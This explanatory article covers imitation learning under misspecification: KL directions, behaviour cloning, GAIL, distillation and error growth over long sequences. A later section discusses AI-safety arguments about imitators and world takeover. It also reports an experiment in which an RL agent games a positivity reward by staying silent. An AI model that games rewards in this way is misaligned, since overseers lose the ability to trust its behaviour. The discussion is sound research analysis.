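# Training a policy to imitate what it cannot represent

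## What does it mean that a policy cannot represent its target?

Imitation learning methods train a machine to act by having it copy a demonstrator, which may be a person, a hand-written program or another trained model. Engineers use them for cars, robots, game players and language models, largely because showing good behaviour is easier than writing a formula that scores it. But the machine cannot always copy the demonstrator exactly. For example, a human driver may brake because a horn sounds behind the car. If the training data contains only camera recordings, the machine is trained on footage in which the driver brakes for no visible reason.

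Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022) give a small example of this case in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*. Three facts about the traffic (ahead, behind and to the side) each take the value 0 or 1 at random, and the horn sounds when an odd number of them are 1. The driver follows the horn and is always right. A learner with no microphone but with cameras on every side can work out from the images whether that number is odd, and so match the driver exactly. Without the side cameras, every policy available to the learner scores 0.5 on average, against the driver's 1, no matter how much footage it has. Training still returns a policy, which can be worse than another the learner could have had.

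### Policies, targets and ways of copying

A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. The policy class is the set of policies that a learner could become under some setting of its parameters, given its inputs and outputs. The target is whatever the training loss pushes the learner toward, which may be a recorded action, a reference text, or a teacher's probabilities. The target is representable ("realizable" in the theory literature) if some policy in the class matches it. Otherwise, the problem is misspecified.

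Behaviour cloning is supervised training on the teacher's recorded actions. Next-token training on reference text is a special case of it, as Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) note in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. The recordings cover only situations the teacher encountered, and a learner that makes a mistake may reach one they don't cover. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger (for "dataset aggregation") in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The learner acts, the teacher labels each situation the learner reached with the action the teacher would have taken, and the learner retrains on all the labels collected so far.

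Distillation trains one model, the student, to copy another, the teacher, which is usually larger. The student often gets the teacher's full probabilities, whereas behaviour cloning would give it a single choice. In *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) give the example of a car at a crossroads, where behaviour cloning records "turn right" and distillation records an 80% probability of turning right. In on-policy distillation, which Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) developed in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies a target at each token.

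### How a loss scores the mismatch

Let $p$ be the teacher's probabilities and $q$ the student's. The usual training loss is the cross-entropy, which splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_a p(a)\log q(a) \;=\; H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

The first part, the teacher's entropy $H(p)$, measures how spread out the teacher's distribution is. The student cannot change it, so training can reduce only the second part, the KL divergence, which measures how far $q$ is from $p$. This is the forward KL because the teacher comes first. Swapping the two gives the reverse KL, which generally has a different value.

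Suppose the teacher at the crossroads turns right 80% of the time and left 20%, but the student's class contains only two policies, one that turns right 50% of the time and one that turns right 99% of the time. The scores below use natural logarithms.

| Student's policy | Cross-entropy | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% right, 50% left | 0.693 | 0.193 | 0.223 |
| 99% right, 1% left | 0.929 | 0.429 | 0.181 |

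Minimizing forward KL selects the coin, while minimizing reverse KL selects the near-certain right turn. Forward KL weights each action by how often the teacher takes it, so a student that almost never turns left is penalized heavily for missing the teacher's one left turn in five. Reverse KL weights each action by how often the student takes it, so a left turn the student rarely makes adds little to the divergence. If the class contained the 80/20 policy, both divergences would be zero for that policy, and both would select it. The choice between them matters when the student cannot reproduce the target exactly, as Song and Zheng (2026) put it in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*.

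Behaviour cloning minimises the forward KL. A recorded action puts all the probability on one choice, so the loss is $-\log q$ of that choice. Averaged over many recordings, this loss is the forward KL plus a constant.

### Four reasons a target may be out of the class

**The learner lacks information.** *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) gives the exact condition. A filter maps each full situation to what the learner observes, so the learner must behave identically in any two situations that produce the same observation. If the teacher acts differently in two such situations, the learner cannot represent the teacher's policy, however many parameters it has. The information that the teacher uses and the filter removes is privileged information, and the resulting difference between the teacher's policy and the best one that imitation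 can produce is the imitation gap.

Their example of the harm has $N$ doors. The first requires a long code, which is the same in every episode, and gives a reward of 1. The others open without a code. One of them, chosen at random each episode, gives a reward of 2, and the rest give −2. The teacher knows which door is good and opens it at once. The student can't see which one is good, so it learns to average over the teacher's choices and picks among the doors without a code at random. Its expected return is $-2(N-3)/(N-1)$, or about $-0.67$ with four doors. It could have had a return of 1 by learning the code, but the teacher never demonstrates the code, so the student has no reason to learn it through imitation.

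A learner that lacks one of the teacher's senses may still have the information it needs, as the car with side cameras shows. Sometimes that information arrives late. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury et al., 2022) studies a learner that must find the one correct lever out of several, where the teacher knows the answer from the start. The learner cannot match the teacher on the first pull, but it can after enough pulls, even with noisy feedback, if its policy takes the whole history into account.

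**The learner lacks capacity.** A trigram model, the standard language model of the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the two before it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) ask such a model to finish "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He". The right endings are "her mind" and "his mind", but both prompts end in the same two words, "out of". If the two prompts are equally common and these are the only two endings, every trigram model errs at least half the time. The deciding word is in the prompt, so the error comes from the model's design, which cannot use that word, and not from missing information. Rohatgi and colleagues list less artificial cases, such as a model of limited size fitted to all the text on the internet, or a weak student distilled from a powerful teacher.

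**The learner lacks the physical means.** Robots have different joints, limb lengths and motors from the people they copy. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a humanoid robot that learns basketball from a person who can dunk. If the robot's motors cannot lift it to the rim, it should learn a layup instead. Even two robots of the same make can differ through wear and manufacturing faults, so one may not be able to reproduce exactly the demonstrations recorded on the other.

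A policy may be unable to represent its target because it has no way to generate the target output. Older translation systems assembled sentences from a stored table of phrase pairs, and often no combination of entries produced the human reference translation. In a milder version, the learner can print the answer but cannot work it out. Kalai and colleagues prompted DeepSeek-V3 to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it returned 2 or 3. Language models receive words as tokens, here something like D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and reached the correct answer, 1. Being able to write intermediate steps in effect expanded what the learner could do.

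Misspecification also comes in degrees. For deterministic policies, *Learning When to Stop* (2026) measures it as the lowest probability, among all policies in the class, of departing from the expert at least once in an episode. Few users would notice the misspecification if the best policy departed from the expert in only one of a thousand episodes.

### What more data and computation can cure

A learner can perform worse than its teacher even when it can represent the teacher's policy. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues divide the difference in performance into three errors. Optimisation error comes from imperfect search within the learner's policy class. Finite-sample error comes from having too few demonstrations. Misspecification error remains because the class does not contain the teacher's policy.

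More demonstrations shrink the finite-sample error. When the target is representable, Rohatgi and colleagues cite a bound on the squared distance between learned and target distributions that falls in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ demonstrations. Without that assumption, the guarantee they aim for has the form

$$D^2(\hat\pi,\pi^*) \;\le\; C\cdot\min_{\pi\in\Pi} D^2(\pi,\pi^*) \;+\; \varepsilon^2(n),$$

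where $\hat\pi$ is the learned policy, $\pi^*$ the target, $\Pi$ the policy class and $D$ the Hellinger distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. The last term vanishes as data accumulates. The minimum does not, and the factor $C$ in front of it grows with sequence length under ordinary next-token training.

More computation can reduce optimisation error, but less reliably than one might expect. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) distilled an image classifier into a student of identical design. The student could represent its target exactly, because the teacher's own weights reproduce it. Yet the student agreed with the teacher on only 79% of the training images after 300 passes through them, and on 83% after 5,000. Agreement rose to nearly 100% only when the student started close enough to the teacher's weights. A starting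 blend of 37.5% teacher weights and 62.5% random ones was close enough, but with 25% teacher weights agreement stayed low.

Disagreement between a student and its teacher does not by itself show that the student cannot represent its target, since Stanton and colleagues' student disagreed with its teacher despite having the same architecture. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (Cho and Hariharan, 2019) found that students disagreed most with the largest teachers, and concluded that the students had too little capacity. That may well have been true of the networks it studied, but the disagreement alone is not enough to establish it.

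More data or computation does not reduce misspecification error while the policy class stays fixed. Using the computation to train a larger model changes the class, which can help when the policy lacks capacity. A larger model does not help the car without side cameras, because the car needs another sensor.

A poor demonstrator is a separate problem, because the three errors measure distance from the teacher and a learner can match a bad teacher perfectly. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis warn that learners take over the mistakes of suboptimal experts, and more recordings of the same expert only make the learner copy those mistakes more exactly. Kalai and colleagues give a very similar list of errors for language models. Some errors come from arbitrary facts with too little data. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a freshly pretrained model can be expected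 to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Other errors come from a model family that cannot express the concept, from a poor fit within an adequate family, or from falsehoods in the training text.

### Three conditions that "cannot" may describe

Researchers say that a model "cannot" produce its target in at least three situations, and the remedies differ.

In the first case, no parameter setting matches the target. This is misspecification in the strict sense, and the trigram model and the car without side cameras are both examples. Success on a single demonstration does not rule it out, since the car could memorise one drive. The mismatch shows when the same picture has two different correct actions.

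In the second case, a suitable setting exists, so the target is representable, but the learner currently gives it almost no probability and is unlikely to reach it by sampling. Language models compute their probabilities with the softmax, a function that never gives a token exactly zero, so in principle they can emit any string in their vocabulary. But a 100-token answer whose every token has probability one half comes up about once in $10^{30}$ attempts. Behaviour cloning can still push toward such an answer because it puts the answer directly into the loss. Methods that learn from the student's own samples have more difficulty. Song and Zheng describe a common form of on-policy distillation that scores only the token the student sampled. When the teacher scores that token low, the update raises the scores of the alternatives in proportion to the probability each already has. The score of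 an alternative at 30% rises 3,000 times as much as that of one at 0.01%, even if the teacher gives the second a higher probability. The variant in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares student and teacher only on the student's 16 most likely tokens, so it never directly raises the score of a token outside those 16, even if the teacher rates that token highest.

In the third condition, the learner can memorise the example but does not learn the rule behind it. The training loss may fall to zero, and the failure shows only when someone asks a different question. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites the "reversal curse", in which models trained on a fact in one direction, such as "A is the mother of B", often fail when asked who B's mother is. Song and Zheng cite earlier work in which student models closely imitated a teacher's style of answering but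 lacked its competence.

Large language models are usually in the second or third condition, because they have enough parameters to fit almost any single reference answer and the softmax gives every token a nonzero probability. However, the full distribution of internet text may be too complex for any model of practical size to represent, and a student model lacks information it needs when only its teacher can see the answer. The misspecification theorems of Rohatgi and colleagues and Espinosa-Dice and colleagues concern the first condition, so a language model's poor performance after training on expert answers is not by itself evidence for them.

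## What does the policy learn instead?

If no policy in the class matches the target, training looks for the policy in the class with the lowest loss. In the earlier notation, but with $D$ now standing for whatever mismatch the loss computes, the learned policy is

$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi} D(\pi^*,\pi).$$

Mathematicians call finding the nearest policy a projection, because it is like finding the spot on a floor nearest to a lamp above it. The formula has no term for how well a policy performs the task, so the nearest policy may not be the best one available.

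This hardly matters when the nearest policy is very close to the teacher. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If a task scores behaviour between 0 and 1, the average scores of learner and teacher differ by at most the total variation distance between their behaviours. A learner at a distance of 0.01 therefore scores at most 0.01 below the teacher on average. But if the learner can get no nearer than 0.95, the bound allows almost any difference in score, and a policy farther from the teacher may do much better at the task than the nearest one.

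*Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) gives a simple example. The actions are arranged in a row, and the learner's probabilities can only rise or only fall along it, while the expert favours both ends. No policy in the class comes close to the expert's action probabilities. But the reward also only rises or only falls along the row, so a learner that almost always chose the better end would outscore the expert. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues therefore aim instead for a policy that performs well under every reward function in an assumed set.

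Most imitation methods minimise a distance, but the distance varies. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) identified several of these distances in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*. Behaviour cloning minimises the forward KL, and DAgger minimises an upper bound on total variation. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell the learner's behaviour from the teacher's, and rewards the learner for fooling it. In effect this minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL from each of the two distributions to an even mixture of them. As with the two orders of KL, the choice among these measures matters when the learner cannot match the teacher exactly.

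### Steering around an obstacle

In an example from Ke and colleagues, a racing driver sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right. The learner can output only a normal distribution of fixed width, and after behaviour cloning it drives into the obstacle.

The arithmetic is short. Suppose the teacher steers to −1 or +1 with equal chance and the obstacle is at 0. A learner that steers to $\mu$ has an average squared error of

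$$\tfrac12(\mu-1)^2+\tfrac12(\mu+1)^2=\mu^2+1,$$

which is lowest at $\mu=0$, the middle of the obstacle. Maximum likelihood gives the same centre, because the best-fitting normal distribution takes the mean of the recorded actions as its own. If the learner can also adjust its width, the standard deviation becomes 1, the spread of the teacher's actions, and the learner hits the obstacle only some of the time.

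The reverse KL needs a teacher with some spread, so suppose each of the teacher's two choices is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1. Suppose also that the obstacle covers everything within 0.5 of the centre.

| Learner's policy | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Chance of hitting the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred on 0, standard deviation 0.1 | 49.3 | 42.7 | nearly 100% |
| Centred on 0, standard deviation 1 | 1.6 | 18.1 | 38% |
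| Centred on +1, standard deviation 0.1 | 99.3 | 0.69 | nearly 0% |

Minimising the forward KL selects the wide distribution over the obstacle. Minimising the reverse KL selects a distribution on one side, +1, though by symmetry −1 would do equally well. The reverse KL of this policy is 0.69, or $\ln 2$, because the teacher steers to the other side half the time, so its probability density is half the learner's wherever the learner steers. The forward KL of the same policy is very large because it almost never steers to −1.

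Ke and colleagues show the same contrast with three actions. An expert chooses *a* and *b* equally often and never chooses *c*. The learner can choose "always *a*", "always *b*", or a mixed policy that gives probability $\varepsilon$ to each of *a* and *b* and the rest to *c*. The forward KL is infinite for "always *a*", because that policy never chooses *b*, and is $-\ln(2\varepsilon)$ for the mixed policy. Minimising it therefore selects the mixed policy even if that policy chooses *c* 98% of the time. The reverse KL is $\ln 2$ for "always *a*" and infinite for any mixed policy that chooses *c*. Jensen–Shannon and total variation fall between the two, since both select the mixed policy once it chooses *c* less than half the time.

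These results suggest using the reverse KL wherever the middle is dangerous, and *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) reports that researchers often argue for it for this reason. But the reverse KL is harder to use than behaviour cloning, which needs only the teacher's recorded actions. It depends on how likely the teacher would have been to take the learner's actions, which recordings do not show. Ke and colleagues either estimate the reverse KL with a discriminator, which they warn may take exponentially many samples to do well, or query an expert during training. On simulated walking robots, they had to mix in the true reward at a weight of 0.2 before training converged reliably. Those experiments did not test the obstacle problem, because the experts had only one way of moving.

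Minimizing the reverse KL does not guarantee a sensible substitute either. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a language model that should keep its own distribution over answers but drop every answer a checker rejects. For some models and quite simple checkers, no model that writes one token at a time can represent that filtered distribution. The representable policy with the lowest reverse KL may then differ greatly from the target.

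Another option is to enlarge the policy class. Many robot policies now generate an action by refining random noise in several steps (diffusion and flow policies), and they can represent "left or right, but not the middle". *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) tested why these policies outperform simpler ones on common behaviour-cloning benchmarks and found that averaging between alternatives did not explain much of the difference. The advantage came from computing the action in several supervised steps with some added randomness, and a two-step regression policy essentially matched the flow policies. A larger class also does not always prevent averaging, since *MOSS* (2026) cites work in which the alternatives in such policies still became entangled or collapsed into one.

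The obstacle example is best read as showing what the loss permits. The student that could not observe which door was good similarly averaged over situations it could not tell apart.

### A robot that can only stack slowly

In the obstacle example, the learner could fully reproduce at least one of the teacher's two actions. *Against mimicry*, an Arbital essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes a robot that can't exactly match either the human's success or the human's failure. The human stacks blocks successfully 95% of the time, in about 3 seconds, and the pile collapses the other 5% of the time. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack them, but it can fail in a way nearly indistinguishable from the human's. Christiano claims that the robot should fail every time under many natural definitions of the "best" imitation, such as those based on the probability of doing the same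 thing as the human, the KL divergence, or the difficulty of telling the two apart.

There are three possible outcomes, and the robot chooses only its probability $p$ of slow success:

| | Fast success | Slow success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Robot | 0 | $p$ | $1-p$ |

The two can match only when both fail. If their attempts are independent, this happens with probability $0.05(1-p)$, which is highest at $p=0$, so Christiano is right about this measure.

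The result depends on the direction of the KL divergence. The reverse KL, from robot to human, is infinite if the robot ever stacks slowly, because the human never does. It is finite only at $p=0$, where it equals $\ln(1/0.05)$, or about 3.0. The forward KL, from human to robot, is infinite for every $p$, because the robot never produces the fast success that makes up most of the human's behaviour. Behaviour cloning minimises the forward KL, so its loss, taken literally, does not rank the robot's options. If the robot instead gives fast success some tiny fixed probability, as a softmax would, the term for fast success is large but constant, and the rest of the loss is lowest when the robot otherwise always fails. The loss is then only about 0.15 lower than for a robot that succeeds slowly about 95% of the time, but the difference favours failure, as Christiano describes.

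Total variation does not fit the claim. It is 0.95 for every $p$ up to 0.95, and above that it equals $p$. A robot that always fails and a robot that stacks slowly 95% of the time are equally far from the human, so minimising total variation favours neither.

The difficulty of telling the two apart can be measured in more than one way. If a judge sees one attempt, equally likely to come from the human or the robot, the best judge is right 97.5% of the time for every $p$ up to 0.95, since accuracy depends only on total variation. GAIL's discriminator, however, outputs a degree of confidence and is scored on it in training, so the relevant measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This is 0.593 for a robot that always fails, 0.658 at $p=0.95$ and 0.693 for a robot that always succeeds. It is lower for the robot that always fails because a failure could also have come from the human, so the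 judge cannot be completely sure.

So the claim holds for most of the measures Christiano has in mind, though not for total variation, and only with a qualification for the forward KL. The reverse KL makes the robot useless here for the same reason that it kept the car out of the obstacle. It penalises whatever the teacher never does, and the teacher never drives into obstacles or stacks blocks slowly.

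All of these measures treat the three outcomes as unrelated labels, so none reflects that a slow stack is more like a fast stack than like a collapsed pile. The earth mover's distance, which Ke and colleagues mention as a direction for future work, can reflect this. It measures how far probability must move between outcomes, at minimum, to turn one distribution into the other. If fast and slow success are 0.1 apart and each is 1 away from failure, a robot that always fails scores 0.95, and one that always stacks slowly scores 0.145. The best score, 0.095, goes to a robot that stacks slowly 95% of the time and copies the human's failures the rest of the time. This is close to what the user wants, but only because someone chose distances that reflect which differences matter. Choosing them is easy for blocks, but for a long written answer or a plan it may be about as hard as specifying the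 task.

### When the discriminator rewards the unreachable

Training determines which differences a learned discriminator uses, and misspecification can lead to a bad choice. In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano imagines a video game in which the human sometimes collects a star that the learner cannot learn to collect. The discriminator may learn the rule "if it collects a star, it's a human". Training then rewards pursuing stars, and the learner may end up with very few points even though it could have scored as high as the human.

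The problem grows worse as the learner improves. Once it scores as well as the human, only the star distinguishes them. Christiano contrasts this with Abbeel and Ng's 2004 method, which assumes that the learner can optimise any reward in the relevant set as well as the human can. Under that assumption, the learner can always find a policy that the discriminator cannot distinguish from the expert's, so no feature is permanently out of reach. Christiano proposes that the human stop collecting stars, which brings the demonstration closer to what the learner can do.

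Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, used GAIL to train simulated robot arms from camera images. They found that the discriminators distinguished the expert's recordings by visual features unrelated to the task. The learner could not control some of these features, such as the overall brightness or the starting positions of objects. In one test the researchers made the gripper in the demonstrations a different colour from the learner's, which the learner could not change. GAIL then performed worse at lifting blocks, even with measures against overfitting.

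Their correction penalises the discriminator for distinguishing expert from learner in the opening frames of an episode, before either has done anything useful. With it, the robots reached expert level on four manipulation tasks where conventional GAIL failed, which is good evidence that unreachable features misdirect training. But the correction would probably not solve Christiano's game. A gripper's colour is visible in the first frame, whereas collecting a star happens later and earns points, so nothing in the opening frames would mark star collection as a feature to ignore.

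### "Never does anything you wouldn't do"

Imitation is attractive for AI safety mainly because a perfect copy of a person would never do anything the person would not do. Christiano argues that such an AI would not carry out an elaborate scheme to take over the world unless its user would have done so in its place. The argument doesn't depend on a theory of human values, and it rules out a wide range of disasters.

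In the block-stacking example, the system cannot copy the human exactly, so its behaviour depends on how it approximates the human. Training it to imitate is therefore no longer enough to establish the guarantee. The guarantee may also be undesirable, because the useful policy is to stack the blocks slowly, which the human never does.

How much safety survives depends on the loss. A finite reverse KL does guarantee that the learner never takes an action that the teacher never takes. The forward KL, which ordinary imitation training minimises, gives a weaker assurance. If $p$ is the teacher's distribution and $q$ the learner's, the forward KL limits the total probability that the learner gives to things the teacher never does:

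$$q(\text{things the teacher never does}) \;\le\; 1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

With a forward KL of 0.001, the limit is about 0.1%. For the wide distribution in the obstacle example, the forward KL is 1.6 and the limit is 80%. For the block-stacking robot, the forward KL is infinite and there is no limit. Close imitation therefore provides some safety, but the assurance weakens quickly as the imitation gets worse.

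The reverse KL can be infinite even when the forward KL is small. If a human never presses a certain button and the imitator presses it once in a thousand times, the forward KL is about 0.001 and the reverse KL is infinite. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that one can typically expect only a small forward KL from imitation training. In an unfamiliar situation, an imitator doesn't know enough to rule out every action the human would refuse, so it has to give some of them non-negligible probability.

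### How good does the imitation have to be?

Cohen and Hutter (2025) make the case for optimism in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people would accept human extinction if they had such control. An imitator that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation, easy to distinguish from any human. They expect that an advanced imitation learner will probably imitate humans well.

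The last step assumes that the learner can come close to its target. Cohen and Hutter then rebut six arguments that imitators are dangerous, most of which involve a goal-seeking subroutine that takes control of the imitator's behaviour. The six do not include Christiano's block-stacking problem, and some of the rebuttals rely on the same assumption. According to one argument, an imitator may come to plan optimally rather than as a human would, because optimal planning is the simpler concept. Cohen and Hutter answer that a learner that could take over the world could surely tell human planning from optimal planning, and that if a small change would explain the data better, an advanced algorithm would probably make it. Their answer is reasonable if the policy class contains the better explanation.

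Christiano expects that even a machine that is superhuman in many respects may be completely unable to match people in others. This is the main point of disagreement between the two positions, but they conflict less than it may seem because Cohen and Hutter do not need an exact copy. They only need the imitator's errors not to include seizing control of the world, and a robot that keeps dropping blocks is a terrible imitation but harmless. Block stacking shows that the "never" guarantee fails, but not that what the robot learns instead is dangerous. The obstacle example is more worrying because the usual loss selects behaviour that the teacher carefully avoids. Still, a collision caused by averaging two steering angles is very different from a sustained and competent plan, and neither example suggests that projection tends to produce such plans.

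The optimistic argument has weaker evidence about total control. No human has held it, so there are no recordings of what a human would do with it. An imitator in that position would be extrapolating, and Cohen, Bengio and colleagues expect it to be least certain when it extrapolates.

*Just Imitate Humans?*, a forum post, proposes making safe AI by copying human policies, and assumes that the learner's set of candidate policies "includes the truth". In the discussion beneath it, a commenter replies to Christiano that a good approximation of ideal prediction will learn every human ability it can, and that wanting slow stacking as well amounts to wishing for a safe AI of some more capable kind. This position is consistent, but it means accepting that the robot fails every time, because failing is the only thing the human does that the robot can copy. Another commenter warns that imitations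 accurate enough to be safe may be a much smaller target than human-level AI, in which case dangerous systems of other kinds could arrive first.

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) prove a formal version of the safety argument with explicit conditions. Their imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator to act. In a toy problem about recommending restaurants to three fussy clients, it asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, averaged over 20 runs, and no client ever quit. The main theorem states that an event that is very unlikely under the demonstrator stays unlikely under the imitator, except in a small share of cases where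 the true model drops out of the plausible set. Taking the lowest probability yields a bound on the KL divergence in the reverse order, which ordinary imitation lacks.

The proof assumes that the demonstrator's true policy is among the models the imitator considers, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge is infeasible in many contexts. They think it plausible, but do not prove, that an imitator would otherwise inherit the safety of the best approximation in its class. If that approximation were the wide distribution over the obstacle, inheriting its safety would be of little use.

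After imitation, developers usually train a language model further with reinforcement learning, often adding a KL penalty meant to keep it near the imitator. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues tested whether this keeps the model's behaviour human-like. Their agent played a teacher chatting with a student and was rewarded for how positive the student's replies were. The language model Mixtral wrote the student's lines and served as the imitator that the agent had to stay near. The agent learned to stay silent much of the time, because a silent student counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward. When the agent had a total KL budget of 20, an automated judge rated Mixtral's teaching better than the agent's in 89% of comparisons.

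The stricter budget, 10, allows behaviour that the imitator would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues doubt that teachers in real conversations repeatedly answer a student with silence even that often. If they are right, the agent stayed within its budget relative to the imitator but exceeded it relative to the people the imitator had learned from. Cohen and Hutter's argument does not cover such systems, and their conclusion distinguishes imitators from agents that developers train for competence over long horizons. An imitator's small errors may do little harm when it merely acts on its own predictions, but further training for reward can steer the agent towards those errors.

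## Why do small mismatches grow over long sequences?

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the text it continues from. If it picks a wrong token once in a hundred, a 100-token answer is free of errors 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer almost never is. A self-driving car has a similar problem when it drifts into situations missing from the recordings it learned from, because it is more likely to err again there. Some researchers, including Yann LeCun, have speculated that this growth of errors is a fundamental limit on models that write token by token. However, the arithmetic assumes that the error rate per token stays the same as answers get longer, which doesn't have to hold when the model can represent its target.

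### When the class contains the teacher

Foster, Block and Misra proved in 2024 that behaviour cloning with the usual log loss avoids this growth if the class contains the teacher's policy. As Rohatgi and colleagues restate the result, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$D^2(\hat\pi,\pi^*) \;\le\; \frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrations and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies in the class. $D$ is the Hellinger distance between the two distributions over whole sequences. To compute its square, take the square root of the probability that each distribution gives to a sequence, square the difference between the two roots, and add up the results over all sequences. The total is 0 when the distributions are identical and 2 when they have nothing in common. Unlike the KL divergence, it is never infinite. If a teacher turns right 80% of the time and a student always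 does, the forward KL is infinite but the squared Hellinger distance is only 0.21.

If a task scores each sequence between 0 and 1, the learner's average score is at most $D$ below the teacher's. With a million policies, 10,000 demonstrations and $\delta$ at 5%, $D$ is at most 0.058. The sequence length $H$ does not appear in the bound, so the bound is the same for sequences of 10 tokens and 10,000 tokens.

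The probability of a sequence is the product of its token probabilities, so the log loss of the whole sequence is the sum of its tokens' log losses. Next-token training therefore fits whole sequences, even though it scores one token at a time. A longer demonstration also contains more tokens to learn from, which lowers the error per token if the positions share parameters, as they do in a language model. If every position had its own parameters, the policy class would grow with the sequence length $H$, and so would the error bound.

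### How next-token training picks the worse policy

The guarantee fails when the policy class cannot represent the teacher. Suppose the best policy in the class is within a squared distance $e^2$ of the teacher. Rohatgi and colleagues show that next-token training can return a policy whose squared distance from the teacher is on the order of $\min(1, e^2H)$, where $H$ is the sequence length. The mismatch can therefore grow with length until the squared distance is of order 1.

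The proof uses two policies and three prompts. The teacher answers a rare prompt with a string of *b*'s and the other two with strings of *a*'s. Policy A answers those two correctly, but on the rare prompt it picks *a* or *b* with equal probability at each token. Policy B answers the rare prompt and the third prompt correctly, but on the second prompt its first token is wrong one time in five. The rare prompt makes up 0.1% of all prompts, and the second makes up $0.1\% \times H\ln 2$. The table gives the share of answers each policy gets wrong and its average log loss per answer.

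| Tokens per answer | Share of second prompt | Wrong answers, A | Wrong answers, B | Log loss, A | Log loss, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69% | 0.1% | 0.14% | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 6.9% | 0.1% | 1.4% | 0.069 | 0.015 |
| 1,000 | 69% | 0.1% | 13.9% | 0.693 | 0.155 |

Next-token training always selects policy B, even though policy A makes fewer mistakes at every length. On the rare prompt, policy A usually goes wrong within a token or two. The answer is already wrong at that point, but log loss still adds $\ln 2$ for every token, for a total of 69 over 100 tokens. Policy B's loss on the second prompt is 0.22 over the same length. The Hellinger distance, by contrast, counts a wrong answer once, however long it is. More demonstrations do not help, because they only make training more certain to select policy B.

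The second prompt's share rises down the table because the proof uses whichever share does the most damage. If the share stays at 6.9%, training produces policy A for answers of up to 22 tokens and policy B for longer ones.

Policy A's error is mildest when it guesses each token by a coin flip. If it instead gives each correct token a probability of $1/W$, the damage grows with $H\ln W$. With no limit on $W$, next-token training can return a policy that is arbitrarily worse than the best one, relative to the teacher. But errors need not grow if some policy in the class is close to the teacher in chi-squared divergence, a stricter measure that becomes very large when a policy gives almost no probability to something the teacher does. Even with coin flips, policy A is far from the teacher by this measure, because it gives the teacher's 100-token answer to the rare prompt a probability of about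 $10^{-30}$.

### How much a better algorithm could recover

For next-token training with a fixed chance of failure, the factor $C$ that multiplies the smallest possible squared distance is at worst of order $H\ln W$. Rohatgi and colleagues ask whether another algorithm could do better with the same recordings.

In principle, the factor need not depend on length at all. The ρ-estimator, developed by the statisticians Yannick Baraud and Lucien Birgé, compares two policies by the ratio of the probabilities they give to a whole demonstration, and converts that ratio into a score between −1 and 1. For each policy, it finds the rival that outscores it by the most, then returns the policy for which that margin is smallest. Since no demonstration can count for more than 1, an answer that a policy cannot imitate counts against it about as much at 1,000 tokens as at 100. In the example above, the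 method picks policy A at both lengths. At 10 tokens it still picks policy B, but the two are almost equally good at that length. The factor in the proof is 68, so the guarantee is useful mainly for long sequences.

When the student has access to the teacher's probabilities, as in distillation, a simpler method also gives a constant factor. It averages the student's and the teacher's probabilities for the whole sequence before taking the logarithm, which caps the extra penalty for any one demonstration at $\ln 2$. Neither method looks practical for large models. The ρ-estimator has to search for the best policy and its strongest rival at the same time, though this takes little compute when there are only a few candidates. Engineers could train several policies on separate parts of the data and use the ρ-estimator to choose among them, which makes success more reliable but does not remove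 the growth with $H$.

Methods that score one token at a time can't avoid a factor of order $H$. The theorem covers any method that fixes its rule for each position using only the teacher's behaviour up to that position, even with exact access to that behaviour. Such a method fixes its rules for the early tokens before it can determine which choice will fit the later ones. The theorem also covers some interactive methods, in which the learner can query the teacher.

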